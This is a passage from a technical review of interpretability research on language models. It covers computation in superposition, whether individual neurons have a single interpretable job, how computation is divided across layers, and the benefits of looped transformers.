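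One of their theorems is relevant to the selection account. It shows that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains the AND of every pair of inputs, in the sense that a linear readout can approximately extract it. The readout adds the outputs of neurons where the two inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. When both inputs are present, the same-sign neurons have larger outputs on average. Otherwise the two groups cancel out. So by this loose standard, an untrained network contains a very large number of candidate transformations.

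However, someone who knows the weights has to construct a separate readout for each AND, and a later layer uses the result only if its own weights contain that readout. Hänni and colleagues conclude that finding a feature by fitting a linear readout to a model's activations, as researchers often do, is weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to bound how many features a layer can compute. Suppose the weights must be able to specify any ordered list of $m$ ANDs. The same ANDs can be ordered in $m!$ ways, so the weights need at least $\log_2 m!$ bits, or roughly $m\log_2 m$. A layer with $w$ neurons has about $w^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of $w^2/\log w$ features, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially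 with $w$.

An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter measured for stored facts, it could specify about half a million ANDs, or about 170 per neuron. Half a million is far fewer than the 32 million directions available for storage.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to their limit. It computes $m$ ANDs without error using on the order of $\sqrt{m}\log m$ neurons, as long as only a few inputs are active at once. Because no error accumulates from layer to layer, such networks can be chained to any depth.

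This limit applies to arbitrary collections of features, and a collection with a simple pattern can be computed with far fewer neurons. For example, the all-pairs design produces about $n^2/2$ ANDs with roughly $\sqrt{n}$ neurons. It always computes the same ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones, and the readout picks out any particular AND.

### Packing whole circuits into one network

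The same question arises for circuits that run through several layers. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel proposed that one large network could hold many small ones in compressed form. A layer of width $D$ has about $D^2$ weights, and a small network of width $s$ needs about $s^2$ per layer. Any such scheme can therefore fit at most about $D^2/s^2$ small networks, assuming they have nothing in common and every weight holds the same amount of information. If each small network has its own neurons, only $D/s$ fit. For $D = 768$ and $s = 8$, that is 9,216 compared with 96.

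Interference sets a further limit. At the ceiling, each neuron of the large network would be shared by at least 96 small circuits on average, so running many of them on the same input would garble the results. A network can therefore hold many more circuits than it can use at once. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a network that Gibson designed by hand in 2025, which avoids this problem by running one circuit at a time. It holds many small circuits and can run any one of them without error, though it also shows only that such a network is possible.

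### What training produces

A few small trained networks compute with shared neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which normally takes two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative. When the inputs were sparse, the network shared neurons between them. According to Shi and colleagues, where one input wrongly raised another's output, a separate neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero. They also report that *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* found signs of one of Adler and Shavit's techniques, which routes inputs to channels for particular outputs, in small networks trained on pairwise ANDs.

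The best-known example of a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest would give an average squared error of 0.0833 per active input. The trained network's error was lower, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions.

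Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network first places the 100 inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carries that vector past the neurons to the output, where each input reappears with traces of the others. To get the right answer, the neurons have to supply

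$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ cancels the unwanted traces. A network can therefore reduce its error by correcting the mixture, without computing any extra ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the task with an $M$ they could control. With $M$ set to zero, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. As they increased the random entries of $M$, the error fell until the entries reached a typical size of about 0.03, then rose. A network trained with a nonzero $M$ lost its advantage immediately when they continued training with $M$ set to zero, so $M$ was not just helping training find a better solution. The neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions most closely tied to $M$. Weights they derived from $M$ alone also brought the error below 0.0833 but did not match the trained network, so part of its mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and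 colleagues point out that the error curves come from single training runs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who also worked on the critique, then got the network to compute in superposition by removing the mixture and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Ignoring half the inputs leaves a few large errors, which the fourth power penalises much more heavily than the square does. With squared error, the network still learned half the inputs and ignored the rest. It learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that ignored half. Exponents from 2.5 to 8 had a similar effect.

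They also worked out how this network operates. Each input activates its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. When they moved one input's activation values onto a second input's neurons, the strongest output became the one for the second input in every pair they tested. A simplified network that keeps the combinations but replaces all the weights with three adjustable numbers had a loss only 13% higher. The random-subset design of Hänni and colleagues uses similar combinations, so training can find at least this part of a theoretical construction. Braun and colleagues built their model to test methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms, and those methods can now be tested on the new version, where the answer is mostly known.

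None of this establishes how much language models compute in superposition. Given the same inputs, a network with 50 neurons computed in superposition under one loss function but not another, and language models train on a third, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The evidence from a real model is indirect. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely affected its output. A network with error-correction layers would behave this way, but they consider the result only weak evidence that GPT-2 small has such layers.

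## Whether individual neurons have one job

Most neurons in recent language models seem to have one main job when they are strongly active, but what they do at weaker activations is less clear. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, but whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on whether researchers study its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One neuron in layer 28 activates strongly on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but both times the neuron pushes the output towards the token "John".

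A neuron's "one job" can mean what makes it fire or what it adds to the residual stream. It also matters how much the model depends on the neuron's weak activations, which descriptions of neurons usually ignore.

### Gated neurons

Most of the 2026 studies used models with gated MLP blocks, often of a type called SwiGLU. A neuron in GPT-2 small compares the residual stream with one direction, while a gated neuron compares it with two:

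$$g_i = w^{\mathrm{gate}}_i\cdot h,\qquad u_i = w^{\mathrm{up}}_i\cdot h,\qquad a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i.$$

The activation $a_i$ multiplies a fixed output vector $v_i$, and the block adds the result to the stream. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)=g/(1+e^{-g})$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. The gate therefore works as a switch, and when it is on, the sign of $u_i$ determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts $v_i$.

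With the gate wide open,

$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac14\big[(g_i+u_i)^2-(g_i-u_i)^2\big].$$

A neuron responds most to the sum of its gate and up directions when $u_i$ is positive, and to their difference when $u_i$ is negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) notes that the sum and the difference are nearly perpendicular, so it counts each neuron as two features. Researchers call the two sides the neuron's poles, and a neuron can have a different job at each pole.

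### Circuits made of neurons

Because neurons looked hard to interpret, many researchers stopped using them as the units of analysis. They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a much larger set. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits made of neurons need to be larger than circuits made of SAE features. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They scored each neuron by its effect on the gap between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about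 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved nearly the whole gap. Circuits made of SAE features were no sparser.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. Some used the coordinates of an MLP block's output vector instead of the neurons' activations, which made circuits about 100 times larger. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, training favors computations that align with individual neurons, but nothing similar favors alignment with the output coordinates. The usual scoring method, integrated gradients, was also noisy. Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the given input and then takes a single gradient.

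They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of the 257 neurons the method returned, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 switched most answers from the capital to the state.

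A small circuit for one task doesn't show that its neurons have only one job, because the same neurons may do something else on other text. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### What makes neurons fire

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons are readable across all kinds of text. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

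The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations the count includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Cammarata argues that most neurons that appear to have several unrelated jobs developed through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job grows in small, related steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic.

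The essay also reinterprets the best-known mixed neuron, which is in the image model InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 (2026) writes in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, that under the new interpretation the neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of flame, and round shapes drive it negative. In another famous case, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks those neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera.

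To test what happens when a network runs short of neurons, Cammarata also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, according to 高. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader version of one job, such as detecting curves at every angle, whereas superposition would predict that each had several unrelated jobs. This may be a weak test of superposition, because simple shapes are common in photographs and the theory predicts that mainly rare features share neurons.

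A broad enough description can make almost any mixture look like one job, so a description needs to predict something new. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neuron descriptions this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Its judgements were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, but a vague description could pass that test. In a harder test, which covered only strong activations, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything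 in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

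Other tests give weaker evidence that individual neurons have one job. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a model in which only the most active neurons pass on their outputs. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then sorted 20 new examples into active and silent. Its average accuracy was 0.866, which was 43% higher than for an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies a score of only about 0.61 for the ordinary model's neurons, where guessing would score 0.5. That score is far below the 95% for Qwen3.6, but the two tests used different models, describing systems and examples.

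Whether a neuron appears to have one job seems to depend a lot on how strongly the chosen examples activate it. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well an automated judge could tell neurons apart by the text that activated them. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples included only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. This helps reconcile Cammarata's essay with work such as *NeuronScope* (2026), which holds that many neurons respond to distinct and often unrelated patterns that no single description can capture.

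A rare job can also go unnoticed if the test text never triggers it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Undiscovered behaviour is most likely on unusual inputs like these, so good predictions on ordinary text provide limited reassurance.

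### What neurons add to the output

A neuron's output is simpler than its input, because the neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). To interpret each vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which translates a vector into the concepts it promotes.

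In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could add one concept in one context and another concept in a different context without counting toward that 1%.

When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, their meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model, which suggests that many layers share a common set of directions. Facts were spread across neurons, and it usually took changes to many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact could still be read from them as a group.

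These results depend on the accuracy of the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt its average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Noise in the original lens could hide a neuron's second meaning or suggest one that isn't there.

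A direction may not even have a single meaning. Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths it is applied at. Neurons also add their vectors at varying strengths, so their effects could change in the same way. But Hewitt trained the vector to do this, and there is no evidence yet that ordinary neurons behave like it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer behaviour about as well as vectors trained for the purpose, so their readings of neurons are at least good enough to choose useful ones.

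### How much weak activations matter

In every layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which is small for such a large cut but not negligible. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, in which loss falls with the 0.076 power of model size, a model with about 30% fewer parameters would have the same increase in loss.

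Shabalin and Piotrowski made deeper cuts, keeping around 50 of the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Without any correction, the error in reproducing the layer's output exceeded the output's variance. But after they trained one linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder. The weak activations therefore have a large combined effect on the layer's output, though much of it either doesn't affect the model's predictions or is simple enough for a linear map to replace.

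At least some neurons also represent different things at different activation strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) linked concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation. Intervening only within a concept's range did much less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron.

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got bigger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed still rose, because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell.

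| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between "have" and "has" is one narrow decision, while average loss depends on everything that helps to predict the next token. They also mean that a complete account of a large model's prediction would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one were readable.

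The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept also excludes the shared expert, an MLP block that runs on every token and which they did not prune. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai puts the share of active neurons kept at about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the share needed falls to 12%.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. It sorts tokens into groups, and a neuron that receives only one group has fewer kinds of token to respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai regrouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective as with the router's groups. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. Qwen3.6 may differ because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing, but inneratom-ai has not run this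 check on it.

### Whether readable neurons refute superposition

Even if individual neurons were readable, the residual stream could still use superposition, and might have to. Neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so if they all had distinct jobs, their output directions would have to overlap. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) similarly expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The argument applies to well-trained models near full capacity.

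Readable neurons are stronger evidence against computation in superposition. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. If language-model neurons worked the same way, each should have about that many unrelated triggers at high activation, but neither Cammarata nor Tigges and colleagues found many such neurons. One job per pole still allows two features per neuron, with opposite effects on the output, like the opposite pairs that small networks learn.

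Many of the features that transcoders find are just individual neurons, even though transcoders should also reveal any features hidden in combinations of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders and found that about half of the feature activations in late layers came from features that closely match a single neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, these features accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP block responds to small changes in its input. The remaining features were less likely to reappear when training started from different random weights, so some of them, and with them part of the evidence for superposition inside MLP blocks, may be artifacts of the method.

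Some concepts seem to need several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, and a transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases. Individual neurons did so in close to zero cases in dense models and 20.1% in a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in layer 22, and none was specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses these combinations as units.

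Facts have to share neurons, but the facts that share a neuron can be related. For example, a "John" neuron can contribute to every fact whose answer is John, while other neurons supply the rest of each fact. A hundred such neurons form 4,950 pairs, so a model could distinguish far more facts than it has neurons while each neuron kept an interpretable job.

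## How computation is divided among layers

Most large language models seem to build their predictions in the earlier and middle layers, then use many of the later ones for small corrections. Effective depth is the number of layers that contribute new computation rather than refine the output. Estimates range from about half of a model's layers to more than 90%, depending on the method. Models that run the same layers several times add steps without adding parameters, so they test the effect of depth more directly. They reason much better than models of the same size that run each layer once, but they don't store more facts.

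### Removing and swapping layers

Early evidence of wasted depth came from damaging trained models. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Lad and colleagues skipped layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and found that models tolerated this everywhere except near the first and last layers. Sun, Pickett and colleagues got similar results. All three teams found an exception in mathematics, according to Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

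The residual stream makes this kind of damage less drastic than it sounds. When a layer is missing, the next one still receives everything that the other layers wrote. Swapping is harmless when updates are small. Suppose two neighbouring layers add $f(h)$ and $g(h)$ to the stream. In the normal order, the result is

$$h + f(h) + g\big(h+f(h)\big) \approx h + f(h) + g(h),$$

because a small change in its input barely alters what the second layer adds. The right-hand side is the same in either order. Tolerance for swapping therefore suggests that neighbouring layers rarely depend on each other. A layer may still depend on one much further back, as an induction head can depend on a previous-token head.

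### What the later layers do

Csordás and colleagues studied both intact and damaged models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the layer's update is $\Delta_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$. The simplest measure of its contribution is its relative size, $\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert/\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert$. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers.

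The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. A cosine near zero between an update and the stream suggests that the layer is writing new features, a negative cosine suggests that it is erasing existing ones, and a positive cosine suggests that it is strengthening them. Apart from an early stretch of strengthening, layers in the first half mostly erased existing features, and layers in the second half mostly strengthened them. This interpretation is rough because features in superposition overlap and a layer can strengthen an old feature while writing a new one.

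Skipping layers gives causal evidence. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_\ell\rVert},$$

where $\bar\Delta_\ell$ is the update after the skip. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, so that a layer would count even if the model needed it only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the updates of the layers after it, but it affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The later layers therefore matter, but they work largely independently of one another.

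In another version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the positions after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a layer's output can reach later positions only through the layers above it. But the number of layers above falls steadily with depth, so this can't easily explain a sharp drop at the middle.

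Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. These early predictions began to approach the final one at around the depth where the other measures changed. Together, the measurements suggest that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, and that the second half adjusts the next-token probabilities.

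### Larger models and reasoning models

The boundary at the middle of the network is less definite than these results suggest. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) used three of the measures to define where refinement starts in the Qwen2.5 family. They placed it, in turn, at the layer where the average cosine turns positive, the layer where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction is half its maximum, and the layer where the two lists of top five tokens first overlap by more than 0.3. The table gives the share of layers up to each of these points on GSM8K.

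| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Distance halves | Top-five overlap passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Measured with the logit lens, refinement takes up less than a fifth of the layers. The thresholds are arbitrary, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the distance halved at layer 20 on one test and layer 24 on another, but at layer 1 on GSM8K. The more reliable result is that the share does not shrink much, if at all, as models get bigger, and larger models have more layers on both sides of the boundary.

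Csordás and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training linear maps from each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen2.5 14B. A layer of the large model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the small model. The large model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers in smaller steps. If it had used its extra layers for a new stage of processing, the small model's activations should have predicted that stage poorly.

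Training a model to write long chains of reasoning doesn't seem to change this. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For the 14B pair, the cosine turned positive at layer 30 of 48 in both versions, on both GSM8K and harder competition problems. The reasoning versions probably do better because they write more tokens rather than because they do more within each forward pass.

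### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in successive steps within one pass, problems with more steps should use later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. The score did not rise with the number of facts a question required or with the difficulty of competition maths problems. Hu and colleagues also found no consistent trend from everyday language understanding to GSM8K to competition maths. For the 32B base model, the cosine measure gave layers 43, 46 and 46 for these tasks respectively, and the halving measure gave 60, 57 and 59.

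Both teams averaged over the tokens of whole answers, which could hide the effect because most tokens in the solution to a hard problem are easy to predict, such as the end of a word or a number copied from the question. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using questions with a one-token answer. Each question consisted of a short story about a family and an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Answering required combining 2 to 10 relationships.

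In several of the larger models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they were also poor at the task. The researchers then changed one relationship in a story and patched in the original activation, layer by layer, to see when the information moved to other positions. In longer stories it generally moved earlier, which left more layers for combining it with the rest of the story. The patching results come from at most 30 stories per condition, and part of the pattern disappeared when the stories used a wider mix of relationships.

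Fine-tuning made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, answers to longer stories emerged later in the network, and the models spread the work over many more layers. These models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than any in training. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention layers, the models avoided both problems, but their answers emerged at about the same depth whatever the length of the story. Using the whole network for one task may therefore make it less useful for others.

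Csordás and colleagues also found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths problems used more depth for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answer, not the question. A question is mostly unpredictable, so learning to predict it may take up layers that could otherwise compute the solution. That comparison rests on four examples, but it fits with Curth and colleagues' results. A transformer can learn to use more depth on harder inputs, but ordinary pretraining seems to encourage this only weakly.

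### Why added layers contribute little

Part of the explanation may be the way transformers normalise their activations. In most recent models, each attention module and MLP block reads a rescaled copy of the stream but adds its output to the unscaled stream. At the start of training, the outputs are all about the same size, while the stream grows with every addition. If the outputs have size 1 and unrelated directions, the stream has size $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ additions, and the next output is only $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the stream. In an 80-layer model with two additions per layer, the next output is 22% of the stream's size after 10 layers, 11% after 40 and 8% at the end.

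A model could compensate by learning larger weights in its later layers, but most training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. In 2025, a team led by another researcher named Sun called the resulting weakness of late layers the "curse of depth" and proposed changing the normalisation to reduce it. The argument explains why late updates are small, but not why they shrink so suddenly. The formula predicts a steady decline of less than a third between layers 40 and 80, whereas Csordás and colleagues saw a sharp drop near the middle.

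Another explanation is that many layers do nearly the same job and the model benefits from averaging them. If each of $L$ layers contributes an estimate with an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the average has variance $\sigma^2/L$, so doubling the number of layers halves the variance. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found a similar trend in about 200 training results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They split the loss into parts that depend on width, depth and the amount of data, and found that the depth part was inversely proportional to depth raised to the power $1.2 \pm 0.3$.

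They also measured how far each layer rotates the residual stream. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers rotated it by nearly a right angle. Most middle layers rotated it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and these angles were proportionally smaller in deeper models in the family. Few tokens stopped changing early, and those that did were usually the first tokens of documents. If layers built increasingly abstract features one stage at a time, easy tokens should also have stopped changing early. Successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which fits averaging better than gradual movement along a smooth path. But averages over ordinary text are weak evidence about the rare tokens that need a long computation, so the middle layers could do both averaging and long computations.

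Late layers have weak effects outside language too. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) reports similar tests on 26 protein models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in hidden ones. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on later computation, and the contrast with earlier layers grew with model size. Predicting text from left to right therefore can't be the main cause of late layers' weak effects.

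The exceptions show that the architecture doesn't determine the pattern. ESM3, which processes both protein sequences and structures, improved its predictions of mutation effects mostly in the last 40% of its layers. Its early layers seem to bring the two kinds of input into a common form. In ProGen3, a family of mixture-of-experts models, the weakness of late layers did not grow with model size.

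A model can also have more layers than its task has steps. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on artificial languages generated by a four-level grammar. The best way to predict the next token in these languages takes seven steps, which work out the structure of the text from the bottom level up and then work back down to the next token. An 8-layer transformer learned something close to this procedure, and its layers encoded the results of the steps in order. Transformers with more layers spread the same sequence across all their layers.

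The grammar transformers composed their results step by step, but additional layers only spread the same computation over more depth. This complicates the interpretation of the linear maps between Qwen models. A small and a large model can both be composing results step by step even if the same stages appear at the same relative depth in each. The match shows that the larger model added no new stage, perhaps because little of its training text required one.

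### Why removable layers may still be needed

A layer that can be removed with little effect on a model's MMLU score may still be necessary for other tasks. MMLU questions are multiple choice with four options, so small errors in the probabilities rarely change the answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested removing layers on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. Removing some middle and deep layers sharply reduced accuracy in both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. This agrees with the exception for mathematics in the 2024 experiments.

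The drop doesn't prove that these layers carry out later steps of the reasoning, because a long written solution also gives small errors many chances to ruin the answer. If removing a layer added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, only 13% of otherwise correct 200-token solutions would remain correct. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare maths with other tasks that need equally long and exact answers.

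A layer can do substantial computation even when its output is redundant. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) makes this distinction and cites work in which predictions read from an intermediate layer were better than those from the last layer. Curth and colleagues saw an extreme case in Phi-4-Reasoning. On stories with ten relationships, its accuracy reached up to 50% at intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the end, where the model often predicted a blank line to fill in. The late layers changed the output a great deal, probably to suit the format of the text, and made it less accurate.

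### Running the same layers more than once

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. A 4-layer block run six times has as many parameters as a 4-layer model and performs as many steps as a 24-layer model. Comparing it with those two models shows how much of the benefit of depth comes from additional steps and how much from additional weights.

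On some tasks, nearly all the benefit of adding layers comes from the extra computation steps rather than the extra parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained models to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate results. A 12-layer model got every sum right, and a one-layer model got none. One layer run 12 times got 99.6% right, with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's layer parameters. The result was similar on a harder version of the induction task, which required 32 chained lookups, each starting from the letter the previous one had found. One layer scored 49%, and the same layer run six times scored 99.5%.

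Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models with up to a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent. Closed-book questions test recall of facts stored in the weights. The reasoning exercises include following a chain of variable assignments, such as finding c given a = 1 and c = a.

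| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run 6 times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

Both looped models beat the 24-layer model on the reasoning exercises, despite being worse at predicting ordinary text and recalling facts. The first and last layers seem to need their own weights. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle of a 12-layer model, running 24 layers in total, it scored 11.0% on closed-book questions, nearly matching the full 24-layer model. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that fill in hidden tokens. With training computation held fixed, looping a few early-middle layers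 worked best, and looping more than six was worse than not looping.

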